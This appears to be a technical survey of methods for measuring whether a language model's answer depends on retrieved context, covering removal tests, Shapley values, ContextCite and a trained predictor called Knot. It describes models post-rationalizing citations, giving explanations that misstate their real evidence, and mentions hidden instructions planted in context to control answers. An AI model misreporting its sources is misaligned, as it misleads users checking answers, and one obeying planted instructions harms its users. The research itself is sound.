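# Predicting whether a language model's answer depends on supplied context, and whether its explanations say so truthfully

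## What it means for an answer to depend on supplied context

A large language model is a program that writes text one piece at a time, having learned from an enormous body of writing which piece is likely to come next. Many products give the model documents along with the user's question, such as search results or pages from a company's files. When a search step picks the documents, the method is called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. The model may base its answer on the documents, on what it learned in training, or on both, and the wording of the answer seldom shows which. This matters to anyone who has to check the answer, or who supplied the documents because the model's knowledge was out of date.

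In an example from *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024), a model receives the question "What is the capital of Germany?" and two passages. Passage 1 reads "The capital of Germany is Berlin", and passage 2 reads "Berlin has the best night-life". The model answers "Berlin" and cites passage 1. The paper examines whether a citation shows where an answer came from.

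The two passages make up the *supplied context*, meaning any text the model receives with the question, such as passages, search results, notes, or statements that an earlier step produced. A *unit* is one removable piece of the context, which is a passage here and a sentence in other experiments. *Parametric knowledge* is what the model learned in training and can state without the context. It is named after the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. *Desiderata for the Context Use of Question Answering Systems* (Shaier, Hunter and von der Wense, 2024) counts a model as knowing a fact if it answers the question correctly with no context. This test is workable, but it only makes sense for questions about the world at large, since no model can explain what a narrator meant without the story. It also counts lucky guesses as knowledge, especially where the model picks from a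 few options.

### Removal tests and sensitivity

A *removal test* runs the model again with one or more units deleted and compares the answers. Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Dependency Estimation for Reliable Question Answering*, give the general form. Write q for the question, C for the full set of units and f for the model, so that the original answer is a = f(q, C). Now delete a set S of units and keep the question and the remaining units as they were. The model gives a second answer, a_S = f(q, C without S). The *sensitivity* of S is the discrepancy between the two:

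sensitivity(S) = Δ(a, a_S), a number from 0 to 1

Here Δ is whatever measure of difference the experimenter chooses, and different measures can give different results for the same change. If deleting passage 1 lowers the probability of "Berlin" from 0.99 to 0.80, a measure that only checks whether the answer is the same word gives 0, while one that subtracts the probabilities gives 0.19. Tong and colleagues combine the loss of correctness with the change in meaning, so a model that swaps one wrong answer for another still counts as somewhat sensitive.

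S can contain a single unit or the whole context. *Leave-one-out* tests delete one unit at a time, while Shapley calculations average a unit's effect over many combinations of the others. With either method, the result is specific to the model, the question, the set of units and the way they are deleted. For example, adding a third passage that repeats passage 1 may reduce the sensitivity of passage 1 to zero, even though its text is unchanged.

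The philosopher David Lewis defined causal dependence in nearly the same way in 1973. When two events have both happened, the second depends on the first if it would not have happened without the first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) also gives his later version for events that involve chance, where the effect depends on the cause if the effect's probability would have been much lower without the cause. Comparing a model's answers with and without the context corresponds to the earlier definition, and comparing the probabilities of an answer corresponds to the later one. Removal tests share a difficulty with Lewis's theory.

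### Four questions about one answer

People who ask whether the model "relied on" the passages may have any of these in mind:

- Would the answer change without the passages?
- Which source did the model draw on, the passages or its parametric knowledge?
- Does the model's own account of its evidence match what happened?
- Is the answer correct, and is the reasoning behind it sound?

A removal test shows whether the answer would change without the context, but it doesn't establish where the original answer came from. If a model says "Berlin" with no passages, it can answer from memory, but it may not have done so when it had the passages. Experiments with faulty context show that models often fail to use what they know. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) tested a Qwen model and a Llama model on questions they had answered correctly with no context, between 265 and 296 per condition. The models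 were then given faulty context and a prompt that allowed them to use their own knowledge. With what the paper calls a broken context, they got only 66.2% (Qwen) and 68.3% (Llama) of these questions right, and most of the failures were refusals to answer. With a context that contained a wrong fact, they got 8.2% and 12.0% right; Qwen mostly copied the wrong fact, while Llama mostly abstained. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) claims that even irrelevant context suppresses parametric knowledge.

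A *self-report* is a model's statement about the evidence it used, whether an explanation, a citation or a reply to a direct question. Wallat and colleagues describe three ways a model could arrive at a citation in the Berlin case. It may have taken the answer from passage 1 and cited it. It may have produced the answer from memory, then cited passage 1 because that passage supports the answer. Or it may have produced the answer from memory and cited passage 2 because it contains the word "Berlin". The user sees the same text in the first two cases. Wallat and colleagues call it *post-rationalization* when a model answers from memory and adds the citation afterwards.

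Khan and Bhuyan (2026) report a similar case in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*. When asked who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*, a model named Heath Ledger and cited the article about him. The experimenters then pasted four words of that answer into a plot summary of an unrelated Batman cartoon and asked again. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon summary, even though the Ledger article was still in the context. This happened for about one claim in seven on two of their three Wikipedia-based question sets, and for about one in thirty-four on a set built from web pages. A few matching words can evidently change which source a model cites. It is harder to tell whether the original answer came from memory, and the edited summary contained the answer's words, so the model could have read them there.

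Asking a model whether it used the context also gives ambiguous evidence. In *Context or Knowledge* (Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues, 2026), the tested models typically answer "Paris" to a question about France's capital whether the document supports that answer or is irrelevant. When asked afterwards for their source, they name the document if it was supportive and their own knowledge if it was irrelevant. They may be accurately reporting what they used, or only reporting whether a supporting document was present. Afendulev and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison does not distinguish between evidence being available and evidence being used.

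An answer can depend on the supplied context and still be wrong. If passage 1 said "The capital of Germany is Munich", a model that answered "Munich" with the passage and "Berlin" without it would clearly be depending on the passage, but "Munich" would be incorrect. *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) found that using the wrong source substantially raises the risk of error, but many errors remained when the model used the right source, which a model can still misread.

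### Used and needed

Now suppose that the model can name the capital of Germany without any context, and that its prompt also includes passage 1. If passage 1 or both passages are deleted, the answer is still "Berlin". Sensitivity is zero, although the model may have copied the word from passage 1 in the original run. Philosophers call an effect *overdetermined* when it has several causes, each sufficient without the others. *Representation in large language models* (2025) illustrates this with a house that burns down after a grease fire and a lightning strike at the same moment. The house would still have burned without one of them, though both played a part. Similarly, a model can use a passage that it did not need, and a removal test measures only whether the passage was needed.

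Overlap between passages has a similar effect. Suppose we replace the night-life sentence with a second passage that also names Berlin as the capital, and score a removal as 1 if the answer changes and 0 if it does not. If we ignore guesses, the results are as follows.

| Model and context | Delete passage 1 | Delete passage 2 | Delete both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does not know the capital; only passage 1 gives it | 1 | 0 | 1 |
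| Does not know the capital; both passages give it | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Knows the capital; one or both passages give it | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When both passages state a fact that the model does not know, deleting them together reveals a dependence that deleting either one alone misses. Tong and colleagues warn against removing passages one at a time for this reason. Deleting text cannot reveal the dependence if the model already knows the fact, because its parameters also supply it.

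Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, therefore changed the parameters by comparing a base model with a copy further trained on relevant material. They used four published methods to score units for both models. For Llama 3 8B, each method's rankings for the two models agreed at only 0.36 to 0.43, on a scale where 1 means identical rankings and the top places count most. Trinh and colleagues count this as a failure because they think a passage that supports the answer should keep its score whatever the model has learned elsewhere. They worry that a system that discards low-scoring text would remove evidence a user needs to check the answer. For example, a documentation page may correctly state that a command works in version 1 of pandas, a Python library, but score near zero because the model had already learned this in training.

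A score meant to measure whether a model needs the supplied context should fall once the model has learned the fact, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean the method is flawed. But a low score is not good evidence that the context was irrelevant or that the model didn't use it, because a model can use relevant context it doesn't need.

Another test is to edit the context instead of deleting it. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) did this in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, which studies natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. They took examples that a model could label correctly without seeing the context, then edited the context so that a different label was right. Models trained on the full input could follow the edited context. So a model's ability to answer without a text is poor evidence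 that it ignores the text when it has it. In the Berlin example, the equivalent test is to put "Munich" into passage 1 and see whether the answer changes. If it changes to "Munich", the passage can override what the model learned in training. That would strongly suggest that the original answer also depended on the passage. It wouldn't prove it, because a conflict between the passage and what the model learned may itself change how the model produces its answer.

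Lewis illustrated the difficulty with a story about two assassins. One shoots and kills a dictator; the other sees her pull the trigger and holds his fire. The death does not depend on her taking aim, because he would have shot if she hadn't, but she still caused it. Lewis resolved this by looking at an intermediate step. Once her bullet is in the air, her partner has stood down, so the death does depend on the bullet. He distinguished this case from true overdetermination, in which both processes run all the way to the effect. A language model could be in either situation. Passage 1 may have kept the model from using its memory, or the passage and memory may both have pushed it towards "Berlin", and deleting the passage gives a measured effect of zero in either case.

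Researchers therefore study what happens between the passage and the answer. A *probe* is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes as it processes text. An *attention weight* is a number that sets how much the model draws on one piece of text while processing another. A *chain of thought* is the intermediate steps a model writes out before its answer.

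A *dependence predictor* is a trained model that estimates sensitivity, or the source of an answer, without running removal tests at the time of use. Its *transfer* is how well it performs on datasets, tasks or models not used in its training. A predictor trained on labels from removal tests learns to predict need, so, like those tests, it misses passages that the language model used but did not need.

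### Three meanings of "faithfulness"

This literature uses "faithful" for three different relations. One is *explanation faithfulness*, the match between an account of why the model gave its answer and what influenced that answer. Wallat and colleagues apply this to citations. For them, citing passage 1 for the answer "Berlin" is faithful only if the passage supports that answer and had a causal effect on the model's giving it.

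Other authors call an answer faithful when it agrees with the supplied text, and often call this "context faithfulness". *Context adherence* is a clearer term, because an answer can agree with the text without coming from it. "Munich" adheres to the doctored passage, and "Berlin" adheres to the genuine one even if the model took the word entirely from memory. Shaier and colleagues argue that relevant context should always take priority over what a model knows. This is a standard for adherence, and a model could meet it without reading the context on every question where text and memory agree.

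The remaining use concerns methods that rank units by importance, or pick out a few as the basis of the answer. Researchers call the result faithful when it matches what removal tests show; *ranking fidelity* is a better name. It is meant as a way of measuring explanation faithfulness, but Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, show that standard measures of it can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Two of these measures are simple to state. Let s be the probability of the original answer and R the highlighted units:

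comprehensiveness = s(full context) − s(context without R), where higher is better

sufficiency = s(full context) − s(R alone), where lower is better

Suppose a method highlights passage 1 for a model that already knows the capital, and the probability of "Berlin" is 0.99 with both passages, 0.98 without passage 1, and 0.99 with passage 1 alone. Comprehensiveness is 0.01, which is very poor, and sufficiency is 0, which is perfect. Shanklin and colleagues trace such conflicts to the explanation itself, because a reader can take the highlight to mean either that the answer depended on passage 1 or that passage 1 was enough to support it. Requiring explanations to be accurate does not settle which meaning applies, so they would choose based on the explanation's purpose. In the Berlin case, though, the perfect sufficiency score is not very informative, because a model that knows the capital would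 do about as well with the night-life passage alone. Trinh and colleagues raise a related problem with the usual checks on rankings. These checks also work by removing passages, so a method can score well even if it overlooks a supporting passage whose content the model already knew.

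## Experiments that remove context and measure the change

Deleting the whole context takes one extra run of the model, but it doesn't show which unit mattered. Several methods divide the effect among the units. They differ in which subsets of units they delete, and therefore in how many times they run the model.

Most of these experiments keep the original answer and compute how likely the model would have been to write it with less context, rather than generating a new answer each time. A model writes in *tokens*, which are words or parts of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of the answer's tokens gives the probability of the whole answer. Computing this takes one pass through the model and reveals shifts too small to change the answer's wording. Below, p(S) is the probability of the original answer when the model has the question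 and only the context units in S. C is the full context, with n units.

The drawback is that p(S) applies to only one exact wording. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) prints a Llama answer about the musician Steven Wilson that opens with "According to the text". Without any text, the model would probably be less likely to write those words, even if it still named Wilson.

### Leave-one-out

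The leave-one-out score of unit i is the fall in log-probability when only that unit is missing:

LOO(i) = log p(C) − log p(C without i)

Because of the logarithm, equal ratios get equal scores. Halving the probability gives a score of 0.69 whether it falls from 0.8 to 0.4 or from 0.002 to 0.001. The calculation takes n + 1 passes, one for the full context and one for each unit removed. Five passages need only six passes, but TyDi QA needs far more because each question's context is a whole Wikipedia article. The articles that Cohen-Wang and colleagues used had 166 sentences on average and 872 at most.

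### Shapley values

The Shapley value comes from a 1953 solution to the problem of dividing the winnings of a cooperative game among its players. Imagine adding the units to an empty context one at a time and noting how much each one raises the result when it arrives. A unit's Shapley value is its average contribution over all possible orders. Let v(S) be the result with the units in S, such as the probability of the answer, or 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Then

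φ(i) = sum over every S without i of [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

where |S| is the number of units in S. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the units in S come before i. The values of all units add up to v(C) − v(∅), the effect of deleting everything. *Revisiting RAG Retrievers* (2026) relies on this property to divide credit among search systems.

Calculating Shapley values exactly requires v for every subset, which takes 2ⁿ runs, or 1,024 for ten passages and over a million for twenty. Kernel SHAP, a common approximation, estimates the values from a sample of subsets. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) samples ten times as many subsets as there are documents, or uses all 2ⁿ if that is fewer, so ten documents need 100 runs. *MaxShapley* (2025) calculates Shapley values from a language model's ratings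 instead of removing sources. The model splits the answer into key points and rates how well each source supports each point, using at most one call per source-point pair. These ratings are judgements of support, so they don't establish whether the model that wrote the answer needed the source.

### Two copies and two halves

In the earlier example, a model does not know the capital of Germany and receives two passages that each name Berlin. The value v is 1 if the model answers correctly and 0 otherwise, ignoring guesses. By contrast, a question about the total number of goals in a match needs both passages if one gives the home side's goals and the other gives the visitors'.

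| | Both passages state the answer | Both passages are needed |
|---|---|---|
| v with neither passage | 0 | 0 |
| v with one passage | 1 | 0 |
| v with both passages | 1 | 1 |
| Leave-one-out score of each | 0 | 1 |
| Effect of deleting both | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley value of each | 0.5 | 0.5 |

In the Berlin case, the passage added first raises v from 0 to 1, and the other adds nothing. Each passage comes first in one of the two orders, so its average contribution is 0.5. In the football case, the passage added second raises v by 1, so each passage's average contribution is again 0.5.

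Here the leave-one-out scores are differences in v rather than in log-probability. They add up to 0 in the first case and 2 in the second, although deleting both passages has an effect of 1 in each. The Shapley values always add up correctly, but they are the same in two opposite situations: a passage that scores 0.5 could be dispensable or indispensable. One way to distinguish them is to calculate

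v(1 alone) + v(2 alone) − v(both) − v(neither)

which is +1 for the copies and −1 for the halves. *Revisiting RAG Retrievers* computes a similar quantity for pairs of search systems, where a positive value means redundancy and a negative one means that the two give information jointly that neither gives alone. Reporting the leave-one-out score next to the Shapley value would also do.

### ContextCite

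Cohen-Wang and colleagues designed ContextCite for contexts with many sentences, few of which matter. It works in four steps:

1. Split the context into sentences.
2. Draw random subsets, keeping each sentence with probability one half.
3. Compute the probability of the original answer with each subset.
4. Fit a linear model that predicts this probability from the list of sentences that were present.

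The linear model is

log[ p(S) / (1 − p(S)) ] ≈ b + w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ

where xᵢ is 1 if sentence i is in S and 0 if it isn't. The left side, called the logit, stretches probabilities over the whole number line, because a straight line fitted to raw probabilities could predict values above 1 or below 0. The weight wᵢ is the score of sentence i. ContextCite fits the weights with LASSO, a form of regression that penalises large weights and sets many of them to exactly zero.

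In the paper's main illustration, Llama-3-8B answers a question about the weather in Antarctica from a context of 98 sentences. ContextCite ran the model on 32 subsets of those sentences, about a third of the passes that leave-one-out would need. Two sentences accounted for most of the effect, and deleting both lowered the logit by about the sum of their separate effects. 32 passes are enough because the number required grows in proportion to k log n, where k is the number of sentences that matter and n is the number in the context. The same passes can also be used to score any individual sentence of the answer.

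Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite on two models with up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets. With 32 subsets, it matched or beat leave-one-out and scores based on attention, gradients and text similarity. One of their measures sums the sentence scores in each random subset and checks whether the sums rank the subsets in the same order as the actual probabilities. Trinh and colleagues later ran the same check on Llama 3 8B. ContextCite reached 0.97 on TyDi QA, 0.87 on HotpotQA and 0.94 on news summaries, where 1 is perfect. AttriBoT, which approximates leave-one-out with less computation, reached 0.88, 0.76 and 0.85. Trinh and colleagues point out that this measure favours ContextCite because it is close to what ContextCite is fitted to do.

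Planting text in the context provides a more independent check, because the experimenter knows what caused the answer. Cohen-Wang and colleagues hid instructions in the context to control the model's answer. In 90 of 91 successful attacks of one kind on Llama-3-8B, ContextCite gave the planted text the highest score. It did so 90% of the time with a small set of handwritten attacks on Phi-3-mini. These are favourable conditions, because the planted text has no duplicate and the model could not have produced the answer from memory.

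Copies are harder for a linear model. Fitted to the four Berlin outcomes without the logit or the LASSO penalty, it gives each passage a weight of 0.5. It predicts 0.25 with no passages, 0.75 with one and 1.25 with both, but the true values are 0, 1 and 1. With three copies, each weight falls to 0.25, while the Shapley value is 0.33. Cohen-Wang and colleagues expect the linear assumption to fail when many sentences repeat the same information, and they suggest holding out a few subsets to test the fitted model. That test should check the size of the errors as well as the ordering, because the rank correlation in the Berlin example is still about 0.82 despite these errors.

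Kernel SHAP fits the same kind of regression but gives more weight to subsets that are nearly empty or nearly full, so the fitted coefficients approximate Shapley values. In Cohen-Wang and colleagues' comparison, ContextCite's equal weighting found more influential sentences, especially when there were few subsets.

### Estimating every leave-one-out score with fewer calls

ContextCite offers no guarantee about the error of an individual score. Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026) prove such a guarantee for leave-one-out scores in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*. Instead of deleting units, they give each one a variable that controls how much the model's attention to it is reduced, where 0 leaves the unit unchanged and 1 removes it. The log-probability of the answer is then a smooth function of n variables, one for each unit, and a leave-one-out run sets one variable to 1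 and the others to 0.

Calculus gives a way to estimate the function at that point from its behaviour at zero. Backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients when a model is trained, yields the slope for every dial at once. A slope is only accurate for small turns of a dial, so the method also estimates the higher-order terms of the Taylor series, by turning all the dials together in random directions. The proof assumes *stability*, meaning that these terms shrink fast enough for the first few to be sufficient. Under this assumption, the number of calls needed to estimate all the scores to within an error proportional to ε is at most of the order of

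√log(1/ε) / ε

with a 99% chance of success. The number of units does not appear in the formula. Precision is costly, though: going from ε = 0.1 to ε = 0.01 takes about fourteen times as many calls. Liaw and colleagues also prove a matching lower bound, so no method that gets the same kind of information from the model can do better by more than a constant factor. Each call computes higher derivatives as well and costs more than an ordinary pass. It also requires access to the model's internals, which rules out models available only through a company's interface.

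In a small experiment, Llama-3.2-1B answered a question from twelve paragraphs, one of which stated that a ceramic coating turns blue when heated. Liaw and colleagues computed the effect of that paragraph exactly and applied their method to the other eleven. The higher-order terms shrank over the four orders they measured, and the estimates varied less than those of an earlier technique. But they checked stability with the decisive paragraph left in place, and they note that with only twelve paragraphs, it may be quicker to delete each one in turn. The result reduces the computation needed for leave-one-out scores on long contexts, but it doesn't change what the scores mean, so two copies of a fact would still get 0 each.

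### Copies in real documents

Documents repeat facts often enough to affect these experiments. *One Fact, Many Places* (Yuan, Yao and colleagues, 2026) examined two sets of questions about long documents with charts and tables. In one set, 19.5% of test questions relied on a fact that the document also stated outside the evidence marked by the dataset's creators. In the other, 28% had an unmarked passage or image that supplied a required fact by itself. Typical copies were a sentence repeating a number from a chart, or the same amount in several financial statements. A language model labelled the copies, and two human reviewers who checked a sample found that it had missed some.

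Yuan and colleagues then covered parts of the pages with grey boxes and asked four models again, using only questions that each model had answered correctly with nothing covered. When a copy was present, 76–94% of the answers remained correct after they covered only the marked place, compared with 20–53% after they covered every known copy. For 41–56% of the answers, a test that removed only the marked place would therefore have missed a dependence that removing every known copy revealed. Covering random lines of the same total area changed only 3.7–10.1% of the answers. The study used only 25 to 32 questions per model, chosen partly because their facts were easy to locate.

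On these pages, ContextCite behaved much as the toy calculation suggests. With a copy present, the marked passage scored about a third of what it scored without one, and its average rank fell from 2.7 to 13.0. The combined score of all the copies was about the same as the score of a single passage without copies.

The remedy is to remove every statement of a fact together. Yuan and colleagues had a model search each document for copies, check them, and cover the ones it accepted. This closed 78% of the gap in survival rate between covering one place and covering all known copies. Covering every block that contained the same number or phrase lowered the survival rate further, but it hid three times as much of the page, and most of the extra blocks were not copies.

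### When the model already knows the fact

Deleting a passage from the context leaves any copy in the model's parameters intact. To compare base models with further-trained ones, Trinh and colleagues assembled 1,987 multiple-choice questions on cybersecurity, each with six passages. Three passages came from the collection used for the extra training and three from a collection kept out of it. They tested Llama 3 8B and two Qwen3 models, with 8 and 32 billion parameters. On the Qwen3 models too, each of the four methods ranked the passages differently before and after the extra training, with agreement between 0.34 and 0.56.

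After the extra training, scores fell for the three methods that use the probability of the answer, as one would expect if they measure how much the model needs the context. TokenShapley's scores, which are based on the model's internal activations, changed only slightly.

To judge the passages that each method ranked highest, Trinh and colleagues measured accuracy on the base model:

utility = (accuracy with the top k only − accuracy with no context) / gain

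removal impact = (accuracy with full context − accuracy without the top k) / gain

The gain is the difference in accuracy between full context and none. For Qwen3-32B, the top three passages chosen by one method, TracLLM, had a utility of 1.00 and a removal impact of 0.44. They provided the whole gain on their own, but deleting them lost less than half of it. The other three passages could evidently replace much of their content, as in the Berlin case, though here the passages are real.

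Trinh and colleagues also used the scores to guess which passages came from the training collection, assuming that the model already knows the content of a relevant passage that has little effect. The best method was right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. The design made a poor result likely. They kept only questions that the trained model could answer without context, so it did not need either kind of passage. The labels also record which collection a passage came from, and the model may have used passages from either.

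Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, used labels that were closer to actual use. They replaced a value in the retrieved passages, usually a date, with a false one and asked the question again. They counted the claim as coming from the context if the model gave the false value, and as coming from memory if it gave the original value. They tested five sizes of Qwen2.5 and one Llama model on 800 questions each, then checked whether removal scores could separate the two groups. They measured this by AUC, the chance that a score ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

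Leave-one-out reached 0.54 to 0.67, depending on the model, and removing the whole context reached 0.62 to 0.75. Abbas and colleagues ran ContextCite on one model, with 64 subsets per claim, and it scored 0.51. Their explanation for these scores is that swapping a date forces the model to choose between two values, while deleting the passage removes support for every value at once, so the model can fall back on another passage or on memory. The best signal, which averaged 0.79, compared the model's predictions at the disputed value with and without context. Even this signal mostly tracked whether the model already knew the value. One Qwen model could state the value without context for 220 claims, but it still followed the edited passage in 191 of them.

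That figure is the strongest evidence here that a model can have learned a fact in training and still take its answer from the context. But it comes from edited passages, and a model that used the original passage could still give the same answer after an edit.

### Using sensitivity to find unsupported sentences

Low sensitivity has a practical use when the task is to write from the documents. If a sentence in a summary is just as likely without the source, it may have no support there. Bouke (2026), in *Sentence-Level Context Sensitivity as a Training-Free Detector of Unsupported Content*, tests this idea under the name *grounding sensitivity*. The main score for a sentence y is an average over its tokens:

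gap(y) = average of [ log p(token with context) − log p(token without context) ]

The detector flags sentences with a small gap. It needs two passes and no training. A fuller version splits the context into five chunks and deletes each in turn, for a total of seven passes. It also returns the chunk whose removal lowers the sentence's likelihood most. Three annotators judged that this chunk fully or partly supported the sentence in 82.5% of 120 cases.

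Bouke compared it with other detectors on three datasets. RAGTruth contains summaries, descriptions of data and answers to questions; TofuEval contains meeting summaries; and RAGBench contains short answers. The table gives the AUC for ranking unsupported sentences above supported ones with a 14-billion-parameter scoring model.

| Detector | RAGTruth | TofuEval | RAGBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap, two passes | 0.745 | 0.700 | 0.603 |
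| Gap, chunk deletions and simple text features, with a small trained classifier | 0.773 | 0.711 | 0.634 |
| ContextCite | 0.736 | 0.699 | 0.668 |
| Natural language inference model | 0.721 | 0.727 | 0.636 |
| AlignScore (trained verifier) | 0.791 | 0.783 | 0.650 |
| MiniCheck (trained verifier) | 0.831 | 0.788 | 0.647 |
| Language model asked to judge support | 0.853 | 0.881 | 0.714 |

The two trained verifiers and the language-model judge did better than either version of the gap on the first two datasets, though AlignScore's lead over the larger version on RAGTruth was within the margin of error. The natural language inference model scored below both versions on RAGTruth. The argument for the gap is that it can use much less computation. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, it scored 0.717 on RAGTruth using about one forty-seventh of the language-model judge's computation. The larger version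 in the table loses that advantage, because MiniCheck is more accurate and uses about one twenty-fifth as much computation as that version, although MiniCheck first needs training on labelled examples.

Known facts may explain the weak results on RAGBench. If the scoring model can answer a short factual question from memory, a well-supported answer has a small gap and looks unsupported. Bouke describes two other failures. An unsupported sentence on the same topic as the source can become less likely when the source is removed, and so escape detection. A supported sentence whose evidence appears in several chunks may barely change in probability when any one of them is removed. The scoring model also didn't write the text, so the gap is evidence of whether the source makes a sentence more predictable, and only indirect evidence of how the sentence was produced.

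### What else changes when text is deleted

Deleting context also shortens the prompt and moves the remaining text to new positions. Bouke warns that these effects, or broken formatting, can cause part of any measured change. One control is to remove the same amount of irrelevant text, as Yuan and colleagues did with their random boxes. Another is the attention dial of Liaw and colleagues, which silences a unit without moving any other token.

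Neither control prevents a deletion from changing the meaning of the remaining text. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example "John lives in Boston. Charlie lives in New York. He sometimes visits San Francisco." Without the middle sentence, "He" refers to John instead of Charlie. A large effect could come from this false statement, which the deletion created. Removing whole passages avoids most such errors but gives a less precise result.

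The answer can also contain information that the experimenter meant to remove. Suppose a model writes "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old." When ContextCite scores the second sentence, the first is still in the model's input, so the passage with the birth date may get almost no credit for the age. The deletion can also be incomplete. In Yuan and colleagues' experiment, some answers stayed the same because the value was still visible in a figure or a logo.

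Removal tests are also hard to interpret when the model is told to say so if the context does not contain the answer, as Cohen-Wang and colleagues did in some of their experiments. Under that instruction, a model that knows the capital of Germany should say "Berlin" when given a passage that states it and decline to answer without the passage. The test then gives the maximum sensitivity, although the model could have answered from memory. The answer does depend on the passage, but because the instruction allows the model to answer only when the context contains the answer. Models may behave this way without being told to, as the refusals in *Don't Pick a Winner* suggest.

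An experimenter can distinguish the two effects by counting refusals separately from changed answers and repeating the test without the instruction. If the model then answers "Berlin" again, the passage was needed to permit the answer, not to supply the fact. Repeating the test doubles the number of runs, and these methods already need dozens per answer. The number of runs is the main reason for training predictors that use the text or the model's attention to estimate the effect of removing context.

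## Predicting the effect of removal from text alone

Tong and colleagues built a dependence predictor, Knot, to avoid these repeated runs. They ran removal tests on about 1,800 training questions and trained a small network to predict the results from the text. Given a new question and its units, Knot estimates the sensitivity of any set of units without running the question-answering model.

Knot's input is the question, the units and, where the dataset has one, the original passage, but not the model's answer or activations. For the question about the capital of Germany, Knot would have to infer from the wording whether the model is likely to answer correctly without the passages and whether the passages supply the answer.

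### The removals and their labels

Tong and colleagues sampled up to 500 training and 500 test questions from each of five datasets. MMLU has multiple-choice exam questions from many subjects, MedQA has multiple-choice questions from medical exams, and TruthfulQA has questions about common misconceptions. SQuAD questions are about a given Wikipedia passage, and HotpotQA questions require combining facts from several passages.

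Most questions have between nine and twelve units of about 23 words each. Five are passages from a Wikipedia search. A language model writes another four to seven, which are subquestions and short statements of what one would need to know to answer. Some of these statements are wrong or useless. SQuAD and HotpotQA questions also have about three excerpts from the dataset's own passages. Neither the search nor the language model uses the correct answer. The wording of the correct answer appears in the units for 88% of SQuAD questions, but for only 39% of MMLU, 24% of MedQA and 6% of TruthfulQA questions.

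For each question, Tong and colleagues delete up to twelve different sets of units. Some sets are single units or pairs, some contain the units that look most relevant, and some are controls that should matter little. The label for deleting a set S is

sensitivity(S) = 0.4 × loss of correctness + 0.6 × answer change

Loss of correctness is how much the answer's score falls after the deletion, or 0 if the score rises. Answer change records whether the model chose a different option or, for questions without options, gave an answer with a different meaning. Fixed rules score most answers, and a language model judges the uncertain ones.

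Tong and colleagues filtered the data behind these labels in two ways. They kept only questions that the model answers correctly with all units present, so a typical label is 1 if the deletion makes the model give a wrong answer and 0 if it changes nothing. They also discarded many deletions that had no effect, keeping 22% of the random pairs in the training data and 78% of the sets they had picked as most discriminative. They filtered the test labels too, so Knot was tested on a set of deletions in which large effects are overrepresented. Its errors on arbitrary deletions could be larger or smaller.

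### From text to a predicted sensitivity

Knot works in five steps:

1. A language model with 1.5 billion parameters reads the question together with one unit at a time. Knot averages the model's activations into a list of numbers that represents the unit. This encoder is *frozen*, meaning that training leaves its parameters unchanged.
2. A *set encoder*, a small three-layer network, compares the units and adjusts each one's numbers in the light of the others. At this step Knot could register that passage 2 repeats passage 1.
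3. Knot adds simple text features, including the unit's length, its place in the list, its word overlap with the question, the number of units and measures of repetition.
4. For each unit, Knot outputs 30 numbers between 0 and 1. Each number says how far the unit covers one *latent factor*, a quantity whose meaning is left to training. A further number, the gate, can turn all 30 down together if the unit looks useless.
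5. To predict the effect of deleting a set S, Knot calculates how far the deleted units jointly cover each factor, then combines the factors into one prediction.

The fifth step uses a formula called *noisy-OR*. If a(i, r) is unit i's coverage of factor r, then

coverage of r by S = 1 − product over all i in S of [1 − a(i, r)]

The name comes from probability theory, where the formula gives the chance that at least one of several independent causes produces an effect. Two units that each cover a factor by 0.5 cover it by 0.75 together, and a third brings this to 0.875. Each further unit for the same factor adds less than a unit that covers a different factor. Tong and colleagues chose the formula because they wanted repeated evidence to count for less than new evidence.

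Users may also want to know which single unit matters most. Knot has a separate output for this, the *rank head*, which scores each unit. Knot averages that score with the predicted effect of deleting that unit alone.

The main training loss penalises errors in the predicted sensitivity of sets. Two further losses, each with a weight of 0.20, train the ordering of single units. One matches the spread of scores across the units to rough hints from the set labels, and the other penalises pairs of units in the wrong order. Two very small penalties discourage scores that are all alike and gates that stay open. Ordering units well and predicting set sensitivity accurately compete to some extent. In versions without the rank head, adding the pairwise loss and strengthening the other ranking loss improved the ordering but raised the average error for sets from 0.212 to 0.235.

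### Results on new questions from the same datasets

On the 14,270 test labels, Knot's average error is 0.211, compared with 0.277 for the best text baseline, a set of decision trees trained on word overlap and similar features. The Spearman correlation between Knot's predictions and the labels, which compares only their order, is 0.699.

Tong and colleagues also compared Knot with methods that query a language model for each new question. The results below are from a sample of the test questions, and the costs assume twelve units.

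| Method | Average error | Spearman correlation | Model calls per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model asked to rank the units | 0.399 | 0.479 | 1 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.394 | 0.262 | 13 |
| Shapley, 4 samples | 0.273 | 0.569 | 49 |
| Shapley, 16 samples | 0.272 | 0.577 | 193 |
| Knot | 0.206 | 0.715 | 0 |

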